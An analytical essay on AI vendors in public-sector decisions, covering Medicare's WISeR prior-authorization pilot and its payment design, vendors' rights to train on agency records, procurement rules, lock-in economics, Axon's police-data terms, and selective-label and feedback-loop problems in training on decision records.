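The vendor doesn't always keep the money. CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of each quarter before it settles the account. If Dana's surgeon resubmits the request within 120 days of the refusal and the vendor approves it, the vendor earns nothing for the refusal. If Dana wins an appeal after CMS has paid, CMS recovers the payment. But a request resubmitted after the 120 days counts as a new one, so approving it does not cancel the payment for the earlier refusal. If Dana gives up, the vendor normally keeps the money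 unless an audit or other enforcement leads CMS to withhold it.

CMS argues that this design discourages wrongful refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor asks, and covers the cost of handling every repeat request. This gives the vendor a reason to get the first decision right. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, and can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the pilot.

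The cost of repeat requests is probably a weak deterrent when a single refusal can earn a vendor thousands of dollars. Recovering payments after appeals is a stronger deterrent, but it works only if a doctor provides the treatment first and then appeals for payment. Removal from the pilot is the most serious threat, although CMS might hesitate to remove a vendor when each state has only one.

Medicare has some evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. In its call for applicants, CMS reports that half-yearly payments for a group of outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, and that prior authorization contributed to the decline. The pilot's founding notice, Federal Register (2025), cites an evaluation of prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance journeys that found no harm to the quality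 of care or patients' access to it. These results support prior authorization better than they support paying reviewers for refusals, because CMS pays its claims contractors for reviews based on what the reviews cost them.

### Denials and delays in the released records

In January 2026, EFF asked CMS for its agreements with the vendors, the vendors' applications and documents on how CMS pays them. EFF made the request (*FOIA Request*, 2026) under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. It sued in March, and in September it published about 1,000 pages that CMS had released because of the lawsuit.

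EFF reports that two of the vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Vendors missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for a decision. EFF adds that a poor quality score reduces a vendor's pay by only 5% or 10%, and argues that the design gives vendors a financial incentive to deny care.

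The refusals do not show how many patients qualified for the treatment they wanted. CMS allows vendors to refuse requests that contain technical errors, and some of the 20,000 may have come from doctors still learning the new procedure. A high refusal rate could also mean the pilot was catching wasteful care, as intended. The doctors' complaints come from a feedback form about one vendor, Innovaccer, so they cannot establish how often the pilot harmed patients across the six states. The evidence of delay is stronger, because it comes from internal status reports and CMS acted on the problem. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective plan after it failed to meet the limit.

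Other vendors besides Virtix also had difficulties. In October, EFF published over 800 more pages of records, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* that CMS raised backlogs and missing paperwork in the letters and questioned patterns of denials.

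About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the missing functions were ready. Any automatic approvals would not indicate whether the patients met Medicare's rules, so they would be poor examples for training a model.

CMS published its defence of the payment design before EFF released the records, so the defence does not address the particular figures. CMS officials have defended the pilot more generally by saying that prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous", according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that CMS had still not published comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).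 The next month, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end the pilot, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

### Whether a vendor may train its products on the decisions

It is unclear whether a WISeR vendor may use the pilot's decision records to train its commercial products. The accounts of the released records do not show that any vendor has done so. EFF's September report is about delays, refusals and technical failures. On its page about the lawsuit, EFF says that little is known about the data vendors used to train the pilot's systems.

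When choosing the companies, CMS required applicants to describe their experience of training AI models on complex data and coverage decisions, "including the type of data utilized", and to list the health plans and other covered entities for which they acted as business associates. EFF has published the applications of 66 companies, including the six that CMS selected. The answers may show whether a vendor built its existing product on other clients' cases, but that would not establish what rights it has over Medicare's cases.

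Those rights depend mainly on the participation agreement, which sets each vendor's duties and pay, and the business associate agreement, which CMS says "delineates and restricts" what the vendor may do with protected health information. Both override the guide if they conflict with it. A vendor may also need a separate business associate agreement with the claims contractor, which has its own access to Dana's file.

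EFF has published the six participation agreements, which it summarises as covering the companies' duties, payment, oversight and the grounds on which CMS can take action. That summary does not settle who may reuse the data, and EFF's list of the main released records does not mention the business associate agreements. The right to reuse the data would depend on four terms.

| Term | Wording that would favour the vendor | Wording that would protect the records |
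|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The vendor may use records to improve its services generally | The vendor may use records only to carry out the pilot |
| De-identification | The vendor may de-identify records for any lawful purpose | The vendor may de-identify records only for reports to CMS |
| Ownership | The vendor owns models and settings that it derives from the records | Medicare controls anything the vendor derives from the records |
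| End of the agreement | The vendor must delete only identifiable files | The vendor must also delete de-identified copies and any models trained on the records |

The de-identification term could matter most, because the first kind of wording could undo limits on product development elsewhere in the agreement. Even with a right to own models, the vendor would still need permission to use the records to make them. If the agreements contain no relevant permission, HIPAA's default rule bars the vendor from training its commercial products on Dana's identifiable file.

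The published data rules focus on security. CMS requires vendors to meet federal security standards and to report an incident within an hour of learning about it. These standards do not restrict staff with lawful access from training models on the data. CMS also addressed some commercial conflicts of interest. For example, it requires companies to disclose financial interests and forbids them to sell doctors products or services as a way to get approvals. Neither rule covers a vendor that profits from what it learns in the pilot.

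### Whether federal purchasing rules apply

The White House memo M-25-22 and GSA's contract clause probably don't cover the pilot's current agreements. If they did, they would give Medicare a basis for restricting training.

Part of the difficulty is that CMS is testing payments based on avoided spending "in lieu of the traditional acquisition-based approach". The pilot relies on section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which allows HHS to test new ways of paying for and delivering care. Doctors and hospitals usually join such tests by signing participation agreements, and CMS has used the same kind of agreement for technology companies. CMS can therefore argue that the vendors are volunteers in an experiment and that Medicare has not bought anything from them.

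That view can reasonably be disputed, because federal purchasing regulations define an acquisition broadly, as obtaining supplies or services by contract, with appropriated funds, for the government's use. The vendors review requests on Medicare's behalf, and Medicare pays them for successful results. A deal can still be a purchase when the government pays a share of the savings instead of a fixed fee. CMS's claims contractors do similar reviews under ordinary purchasing contracts.

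Section 1115A lets HHS waive some laws for a test. The waivers for this pilot, however, cover provisions that might limit prior authorization or restrict who performs it, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. CMS's position therefore seems to depend on the agreements not being purchases, rather than on a waiver of purchasing law.

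GAO did not have to settle that point because four senators had asked it a different question, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot's founding notice to Congress as a rule. GAO concluded that CMS should have. A court may never settle the point either, because Section 1115A bars judicial review of how HHS selects participants for a test. That would make it difficult for a rejected applicant to argue that CMS should have run an ordinary competition.

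M-25-22 would probably not have covered the pilot's first agreements even if they were purchases, because CMS invited applications in June 2025 and closed them in July, before the memo began to apply to new contracts that September. The pilot's second three-year period starts in January 2029, and the memo might apply then if CMS extends the agreements through an option or holds a new competition. GSA's clause came later still and is mandatory only for GSA's own contracts.

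HIPAA applies whether or not the agreements are purchases, because the vendors handle patients' information on Medicare's behalf. The Privacy Act's section on contractors may also apply. It covers an agency that "provides by a contract" for the operation of a system of records, and a participation agreement could be such a contract.

CMS can restrict training without resolving the dispute about purchasing law. It amended the participation agreement in December 2025 to change how it calculates the vendors' pay, and it could propose another amendment to restrict training on both identifiable and de-identified decision records. CMS can already audit vendors every year and require them to attest that they are complying with the pilot's terms, so it could use the same audit to ask what data each company used to train its commercial products.

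## How the right to reuse data changes vendors' incentives

If CMS asked the pilot's vendors to give up training on Medicare's decisions, they might well want more money in return. A vendor that may reuse an agency's records earns money from both its fee and the other products that the records improve, so it can afford to charge the agency less. It also has reasons to seek out agencies with plenty of data and to resist limits on how it uses the data. Whether the agency pays less depends on how much competition there is when it first buys the system and when the contract comes up for renewal.

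### A cheap first term and an expensive renewal

Suppose a state wants a system to review claims like Dana's, and any competent vendor would spend $10 million running it for three years. If the contract forbids reuse, competition brings the price down to about $10 million. If the contract allows reuse and the records are worth $3 million to every bidder, a vendor can break even by charging $7 million, so competition brings the first bid down to that amount.

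By the end of the term, the winner has trained its model on three years of the state's decisions. Its rivals' systems lack that training, so they would make more mistakes or cost more to set up. If that disadvantage amounts to $2 million, the winner can charge $12 million for the second term and still make the best offer. The state then pays $19 million over the two terms, compared with $20 million without reuse. If the disadvantage is $4 million, the state pays $21 million.

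In general, let C be the cost of a term, V the value of the records to the vendor, and A the incumbent's advantage at renewal. Ignoring interest, and assuming that the second term's records add nothing of value, the state pays

(C − V) + (C + A) = 2C − V + A

so reuse saves it money only if V is larger than A.

This assumes that bidders don't think beyond the first term. A company that expects to earn an extra $2 million at renewal should be willing to bid lower to win the first contract. If every bidder expects the advantage and counts it in full, the first bid falls to $5 million and the state pays $17 million in total. A larger advantage then wouldn't change the total, because it would lower the first bid by as much as it raised the second.

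| Contract | First term | Renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| Reuse, advantage of $2m that bidders ignore | $7m | $12m | $19m |
| Reuse, advantage of $4m that bidders ignore | $7m | $14m | $21m |
| Reuse, advantage of $2m that bidders count in full | $5m | $12m | $17m |
| Reuse, advantage of $4m that bidders count in full | $3m | $14m | $17m |

Real bidders probably fall in between, because the state might cancel the programme or a better model might eliminate the advantage before the renewal. If bidders count only a share s of the advantage A, the state pays 2C − V + (1 − s)A. With an advantage of $4 million and s at one half, the state pays $19 million.

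The state also needs strong competition to get the value of its records. Suppose one bidder sells software to insurers and values the records at $3 million, while its only rival values them at $1 million. The first company can win with a bid just under $9 million and keep most of the value. If it then charges $12 million at renewal, the state pays nearly $21 million in total, more than it would have paid without reuse. Deep discounts also favour large companies that can carry a loss for three years, and they may tempt an official who will have left before the price rises.

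### Chinese facial recognition firms

The best evidence that government data help a vendor's other products comes from China. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies companies that sell facial recognition to the police and other public security bodies. These contracts can give a company access to street video, which it can also use to develop software for other purposes, such as tracking customers in shops. The founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

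The researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could not see what data each firm received, so they used surveillance cameras as a proxy. They called a contract *data-rich* if the agency's prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median at the time of the award, and *data-scarce* otherwise. Of the firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

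To measure output, Beraja and colleagues used a register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer, and the researchers counted a product as commercial only if its description clearly pointed to a commercial use. They then calculated, in essence,

effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

where R is the average number of commercial products from firms with data-rich contracts, S is the same for firms with data-scarce contracts, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the first contract. The full calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between firms and for trends across the industry. Since both groups won public security contracts, the comparison removes much of the benefit that comes from the money, reputation and contacts that any such contract brings.

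Three years after the contract, the data-rich group had released about 1.9 more commercial products per firm (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) than expected from the comparison, an increase equal to 20.2% of the pre-contract level. Government work did not crowd out commercial work, because the same firms also released about 2.9 extra products for government customers.

The result held when the researchers excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, contracts in a firm's home province, and minor software updates, which makes political connections a less likely explanation. But commercial output also rose by about 5.8 products per firm after data-scarce contracts, so the extra data account for only about a quarter of the rise after data-rich ones. The rest may reflect other benefits of the contracts, the data that even data-scarce contracts provided, or growth that would have happened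 anyway.

The study has other limits. It counts products, not sales or quality, and in tests the neural network identified the intended customer only 72% of the time. The researchers did not observe any firm copying police video into a commercial product. They also did not try to distinguish firms that reused the data from firms that reused an algorithm trained on the data, though a contract might allow one and forbid the other. The findings may also not apply well to benefit claims, because faces look much the same in streets and shops, whereas Nevada's rules on quitting a job are of little use to a health insurer.

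The study offers some support for the first half of the bidding example. More firms competed for data-rich contracts, and they bid lower. Beraja and colleagues mention this as a sign that firms sought these contracts out, but don't calculate how much the data lowered the bids. The study doesn't show whether the agencies paid more later, although the researchers warn that giving data to particular firms could discourage new competitors.

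### When learning from data locks a customer in

A vendor's ability to charge more at renewal depends partly on what its model learned. In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish two ways firms learn from customers. In *across-user learning*, a firm pools data from different customers to improve the product for all of them. In *within-user learning*, it learns from one customer's repeated use to improve the product for that customer. A vendor might learn how to summarise a doctor's letter from many states' cases, but it can learn how Nevada's referees treat workers who quit because of an injury only from Nevada's cases.

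A rival that serves several other states can match the incumbent's across-user learning, but within-user learning is harder to match because only the incumbent has done the agency's work. A contract that bans the vendor from using the agency's data in products shared with other customers therefore leaves much of the lock-in. The vendor can still fine-tune Nevada's own copy of the model, and a competitor would have to start without the experience of doing Nevada's work.

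An agency can reduce the advantage by keeping its decision records and giving all serious bidders the same controlled access to them before the renewal. In the bidding example, this would save the state up to $4 million if bidders had ignored the advantage when setting their first bids, but nothing if they had counted it in full, because they would raise those bids in response.

A vendor's advantage from having more data also depends on how quickly additional records stop improving its model. If a model can learn almost everything useful from 5,000 decision records, a vendor with 50,000 has little advantage over one with 5,000. The advantage lasts longer if unusual cases keep improving the model. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Is knowledge power?*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to rivals. In a companion article, they add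 that the resulting lock-in is usually weaker than that from ordinary network effects, where a product such as a messaging app becomes more useful as more people join.

Other theoretical work is divided. *Competing Bandits* (2020) finds that competition can amplify a data advantage until one firm has most of the market, because a better product attracts users, who then supply more data. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) describes cases in which a firm that invested in more data lost market share, depending on how many firms there were and which moved first. According to *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), close competitors have the most to gain technically from exchanging data, but the exchange may not improve a firm's position against its rivals. These papers model firms competing for many customers at once, but an agency picks one vendor for several years, which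 probably makes lock-in more likely than in these models.

### Police video as training material

Axon, which sells body cameras and stores the video for police departments, includes a right to reuse data in its standard terms. It automatically enrols customers in the basic version of its Customer Experience Improvement Program, which lets it use their content to develop "current and future Axon products" (Axon, 2021). A department can opt out by email, but the people in its videos cannot.

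The terms include real safeguards. Axon must remove identifying details as appropriate to each use, and its staff may not look at the original content except to delete it or check that it was deleted. Axon must also publish each new use and give participants 15 days' notice before starting it. However, model weights that contain no customer content do not count as the customer's data, so Axon can keep them after a department leaves. The terms do not mention a discount for taking part.

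An agency could easily misunderstand what it has agreed to. In a contract document published by the city of Santa Ana, California, Axon states that it does not train its models on customer content. It then describes custom agreements on AI training for customers who "elect to participate" in the programme. A police chief might reasonably conclude that the department is not enrolled unless it signs up, but the standard terms enrol it by default. Another version of the programme's terms, Axon (2022), was more explicit and allowed limited use of content "from all of its customers".

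One use of the programme involves records much like the corrections to Dana's draft decision. Axon's Redaction Assistant draws boxes over heads, screens and licence plates in video, and a police employee then keeps, adjusts or deletes them and adds any that are missing. Axon's *Redaction Assistant Model Training* (2026) explains that the company trains its detection models on these edits. The customer gets software that needs less correcting, and passers-by may benefit too if it misses fewer of their faces.

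Axon also trains a model on tens of thousands of body-camera transcripts to generate synthetic ones for testing and developing products. Axon's *Synthetic Transcript Generation* describes using differential privacy and reports potential memorization of less than 1%. It does not give the value of ε, so a department cannot tell how strong the privacy guarantee is. If a department withdraws, Axon stops using its transcripts for future training, but existing models "may retain statistical influence" from them.

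In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley and Yu (2026) argue that AI rewards police vendors for having more customers and a wider range of products. Such vendors collect more data and can then promise better AI, which helps them win more customers. Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions already sell many of the same products, including licence plate readers, and each seems to want to run the central system a department depends on.

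The argument is plausible, but Stanley and Yu do not measure how much of a vendor's advantage comes from data. A department that stores ten years of video with one company would find it hard to leave even if the company never trained a model on the video.

### More fields, longer storage and different screens

A right to reuse data can also change how a vendor designs its product, most simply by leading the vendor to collect more data than the agency's work requires. In June 2026, Axon added the reasons for redaction failures, such as poor light or a blurred object, to the data it may extract. Those reasons reveal little about anyone and should help to fix the software. In a benefits system, the equivalent might be a record of why a reviewer distrusted a doctor's letter, which is far more sensitive.

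A vendor can design the screen so that officials produce better training data. Suppose Dana's reviewer had to choose a reason from a menu for every change to the draft. The labels would be very useful to a developer because they separate legal errors from matters of style, and they might also help the agency spot recurring mistakes. But if the menu adds 30 seconds to each of 200,000 cases, officials spend nearly 1,700 hours a year on it, and the agency pays for that time in wages that don't appear in the vendor's bid.

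The right to reuse data can also change which cases a vendor sends for human review. A model often learns most from cases it is unsure about, so a vendor may want to send those to the most experienced reviewers. This helps claimants when the uncertain cases are also the most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't help someone whose claim the software confidently scores at 0.95 because it has misread the file. The evidence on Axon does not show that the company chooses cases this way, but an agency that lets a vendor set the rules for review should find out what purpose those rules serve.

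Reuse also encourages vendors to keep records longer. Axon keeps the data it extracts for the redaction models "according to business need", which is a loose limit. But reuse does not require long storage. Axon's *Audio Alerts Feedback Insights* describes using short pieces of transcript to create new training examples and deleting any temporary copies within six hours.

A vendor that profits from reuse has less reason to offer a product that prevents it from seeing the data. Stanley and Yu suggest that police departments encrypt their video before uploading it, with keys that only the department holds. The vendor then could not search the video or run AI on it in the cloud, so the department would have to run that software on its own computers. Many departments would find this less convenient, and that may be as good an explanation for why vendors don't offer such encryption as their interest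 in the data.

### Almost free chatbots for federal agencies

A very low price doesn't prove that a vendor is taking its payment in data. A deal announced in August 2025 let each federal agency use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI promised not to train its models on federal employees' prompts or the answers they received, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). FedScoop reported that the ordinary business version came with the same commitment. xAI offered its chatbot Grok for even less, at 42 cents per agency until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

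In the bidding example, OpenAI's offer would mean giving up the value of the records and relying entirely on the renewal. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* describes near-zero prices as a typical way for technology companies to draw agencies in and later lock them into more expensive contracts. An agency that bans training therefore still has to plan for the end of the low prices.

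ChatGPT's price for agencies rose from $1 in autumn 2026. In September, GSA announced a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, at a 50% discount and under GSA's data terms. The increase fits the lock-in explanation, but half the normal price is not obviously an overcharge. The agreement also has no minimum order, so an agency can cut its use or switch to a competitor.

Grok's limited use in government suggests that a low price cannot lock in customers who don't want the product. Reuters examined more than 400 government uses of AI for which agencies had named a vendor, and found Grok or xAI in only three. OpenAI's models, including those in Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234. The inventory behind these counts has gaps and excludes the Pentagon, which has a separate contract with xAI.

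### The reports about Grok and federal data

A more serious concern about Grok arose before xAI's deal with GSA. In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* cited three unnamed people who described how Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was using the chatbot in government. One said the team used a customised version to analyse data. The other two said DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular product.

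Reuters could not determine what data the team had entered or how it had set up the custom version. Experts told Reuters that xAI could use federal data to train Grok and gain an unfair advantage over other vendors, but none claimed to know that it had. Musk, the White House and xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

In the *Congressional Letter to Administration on DOGE Use of AI*, members of Congress expressed concern about reports of plans to train private AI models on sensitive data. The letter relied on those reports and did not establish that any training took place. GAO later reviewed DOGE's staffing and said the president's office did not respond to its requests for staff members' financial disclosures. No public finding shows that xAI trained Grok on federal records.

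The allegations point to an incentive that the bidding example leaves out. If the people who choose a system also have a stake in the vendor, they may favour that vendor even when its bid is worse for the agency, and may not enforce limits on its reuse of data. More competition when the contract is renewed would help little, because the same people could be judging the bids.

### What an agency could gain from reuse

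An agency still has its data after a vendor has used them, which isn't true of most things it could offer a vendor. If a vendor can earn $3 million from records that the state would otherwise leave in storage, a ban on reuse forfeits that value. With enough competition among vendors, the state could instead receive that value through a lower contract price and spend the savings on more reviewers.

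The service may improve as well. A small state might see an unusual kind of injury claim twice a year, too rarely for its own copy of the model to learn much. A model trained on twenty states' corrections is more likely to handle the next one correctly. The vendor also has more reason to correct errors if each correction improves everything it sells. Axon's *AI Auto-Tagging Shadow Test & Feedback Loop* lists a reduction in manual corrections as one benefit of learning from departments' completed work, but this is the vendor's own description, not a measured result.

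Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that privacy limits, or rules that force an established firm to share its data, may leave customers worse off overall. In the bidding example, a vendor that had to give the records to all its rivals might value them at much less than $3 million, and would raise its first bid accordingly.

These arguments are strongest when an agency has several capable bidders and can change vendors fairly easily. They are weaker for a system like WISeR, where CMS pays vendors a share of avoided spending and each state has only one vendor. They also give little support for reusing whole case files, since much of the improvement might come from corrections that reveal nothing about the claimant.

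An agency can test whether it would benefit from allowing reuse by asking each bidder for two prices, one with reuse and one without. If the prices are the same, the agency gains nothing up front by allowing it. If the price with reuse is $3 million lower, the agency can compare that saving with the likely cost of being tied to the vendor later. A health plan would need legal advice before trying this, because a separate price for patients' records could make the arrangement look like a sale under HIPAA.

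## What models learn from an agency's decisions

An agency's records may not improve a vendor's other products, contrary to the assumption in the bidding example. A decision record shows what the agency did, and the agency may have been wrong. The record also reflects rules, budgets and habits that the vendor's next customer may not share.

### The denials nobody appeals

Suppose a health plan receives 1,000 requests for treatment and denies 400. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and appeal officers overturn 70, including Dana's. Nobody reviews the other 300. To train a model on these records, a vendor needs a *label* for each case, meaning the answer the model should learn to give. The easiest method is to count every unappealed denial as correct, which gives an error rate among denials of 70/400, or 17.5%.

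If 40% of the unappealed denials were wrong, there were another 120 mistakes and the rate is 47.5%. In general, if u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the error rate is

(70 + 300u) / 400

| Assumption about the 300 unappealed denials | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among denials |
|---|---|---|
| All were correct | 70 | 17.5% |
| 40% were wrong | 190 | 47.5% |
| 70% were wrong, the same share as on appeal | 280 | 70% |
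| All were wrong | 370 | 92.5% |

The plan can't tell from appeals alone which row is right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 70% looks too high. But patients also give up because they are ill or don't understand the letter, and in Medicare's pilot a surgeon can file a formal appeal only after operating without approval, so the true rate is probably well above 17.5%. The plan knows even less about its 600 approvals, because patients don't appeal approvals.

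The gap affects testing as well as training. Suppose 120 of the unappealed denials were wrong and every approval was right. A perfect model would disagree with the plan's final decisions in 120 of the 1,000 cases and score 88%. A model that copied those decisions would score 100%. If these were two versions of a vendor's product, and the vendor tested them on old cases to choose between them, it would pick the worse one.

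This is the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had described a closely related problem, verification bias, by 1983. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives examples from courts and banks. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared for trial if released, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

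*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on known outcomes estimates how likely something is for people about whom an official already predicted it, while its users want an estimate for people in general. If the vendor trained only on appeals, its model would learn how often appeals succeed among patients who chose to appeal, but nothing about the patients who gave up.

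Even the 70 overturned denials need careful handling. Dana won by producing receipts that the first reviewer hadn't seen. If the vendor labels the original file "approve", the model learns to approve stimulators without evidence of physiotherapy. The model can learn the correct rule if the vendor adds the receipts to the file first.

### Ways to fill in the missing answers

The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to cases with known outcomes. If one in four patients with a certain kind of file appeals, each of those appeals counts four times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get exact estimates. The first is that outcomes are *missing at random*, which here would mean that among patients with similar files, those who appealed were no more likely to have been wrongly denied than those who didn't.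 The second is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of an appeal. Both are doubtful for the health plan, because patients know things about their health that the file omits, and some groups may hardly ever appeal.

Researchers can also use differences between officials, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) does. A lenient loan officer may approve applicants whom a strict one would reject, and the lenient officer's records then show how such applicants repay. This works best if applicants are assigned to officers more or less at random. It would help a health plan less, because approving a request doesn't show whether it was valid unless someone checks.

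Agreement between experts can stand in for a missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers child abuse hotlines, where the agency learns what happened only in cases that staff refer for investigation. If experienced staff would consistently make the same choice, the method treats that choice as the label. The method did best in almost all of the study's simulations, but it fails when the experts share a bias. If the plan's reviewers all follow the same mistaken policy, their agreement makes the mistake look more certain.

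A more cautious approach is to accept a range of answers. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) first proves how badly retraining can go wrong without such a range. Put in terms of lending, every applicant in the paper's example would repay, but the lender's model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. The model has one setting, which controls how strongly it favours that feature. Because the lender sees repayments only from people with the feature, retraining pushes the setting to its maximum, whereas retraining with data on everyone would set it to zero.

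Their remedy is to assume a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and to train the model against the worst case within it. In a simulated lending market, this produced results close to those of training with every outcome known. But someone has to supply the range. A range from 0% to 100% always includes the true value, but it only narrows the health plan's error rate to between 17.5% and 92.5%.

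The best remedy is to collect some of the missing answers. That is hard for a bank, which would have to lend to people it expects to default. It is also hard in intensive care, where *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of how patients might have recovered if doctors had continued treatment. It is easier for a health plan, which still has the files and can ask a second official to decide the case again.

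Suppose the plan picks 100 of the 300 unappealed denials at random and its most experienced reviewers find that 40 were wrong. The error rate among all 400 denials is then probably between 42% and 53%. The plan needs to assume only that these reviewers are usually right, and it can help them by hiding the first decision and the software's draft. If money is short, *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes a way to rank missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of obtaining it.

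### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Collecting every outcome would not help if the outcome were a poor measure of what matters. The classic example is a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that the product predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the product underestimated how ill they were.

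*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the product complied with privacy law, did not use race, and predicted costs accurately for every group. Yet Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Choosing patients by illness instead of cost would have raised the share of Black patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study covered one product at one hospital system, but *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that organisations often still use cost data to identify high-risk patients.

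Decision records contain several tempting substitutes of this kind. A vendor might treat a draft that the reviewer signed without changes as correct, but a reviewer who had it open for four minutes may have been too busy to check it carefully. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that labels produced partly by software are especially likely to reinforce existing biases, and a signature under an AI draft is such a label. A vendor might also treat an unchallenged denial as correct, but some patients give up even when their requests are valid. A model trained on that label would learn to predict which patients give up as well as which requests are invalid.

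### Models that shape their own training data

A *feedback loop* arises when a model influences the decisions that later become its training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors only put patients with at least a 10% chance of survival on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, so the transplant patients die without it. When the developer retrains the model on those deaths, the prediction falls to 0%.

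Feedback loops can also make a good model look bad. If software warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. More worryingly, a loop can hide the harm a model does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that leave patients worse off yet remain accurate after a hospital starts using them.

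Suppose prior authorization software recommends refusing a stimulator whenever it finds no record of physiotherapy, even for patients whose injuries make physiotherapy unsafe. Reviewers usually sign the draft refusal, and surgeons stop requesting stimulators for these patients. The next training set contains only a few such requests, nearly all refused, and the new version recommends refusal with more confidence.

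Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt proves that repeated retraining can move a model towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even if that part is small. Suppose reviewers working alone would deny a certain kind of claim 20% of the time, but the software scores it at 0.8. If the final decisions reflect the reviewers' own judgment by 30% and the software's score by 70%, the share of denials is

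0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

The next three versions therefore score these claims at 0.62, 0.49 and 0.41, and the score eventually settles near 0.2. If the reviewers signed every draft without thinking, it would stay at 0.8.

Hardt's proof assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data with its result, even if some kinds become rare. In the lending example of Valdrighi and colleagues, rejected applicants' results disappear altogether, which largely explains why the two papers reach such different conclusions. An agency can satisfy Hardt's assumption by having reviewers decide a random share of cases without seeing the software's draft. Even then, the model moves towards what the reviewers would have decided on their own, which may also be wrong.

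The vendor's choice of training data also matters. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes an experiment on hospital records in which repeated updates could produce more false alarms while a standard measure of accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more reliable than updating with only recent cases. A vendor therefore has a legitimate technical reason to keep records longer, which conflicts with the legal rules on deletion.

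### One agency's habits in another agency's cases

A decision that is right under one customer's rules may be wrong under another's. Suppose Medicare covers a stimulator only after physiotherapy has failed, but a state health plan has no such requirement. If a vendor trains a shared product on Medicare's refusals, the model it sells the state may apply Medicare's requirement. If the model writes that a patient "has not completed conservative treatment", a busy reviewer may not notice that the state doesn't require it. The vendor can put the state's rules in the model's instructions, but the training on Medicare's refusals might still influence borderline cases.

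Pressure to save money can spread to other models in the same way. The vendors in Medicare's pilot earn money from refusals, but the recorded reason will be medical whether or not the payment influenced the decision. A hospital or insurer that buys a model trained on these records could therefore get one that is strict in ways it never chose, and its staff could not easily trace the cause.

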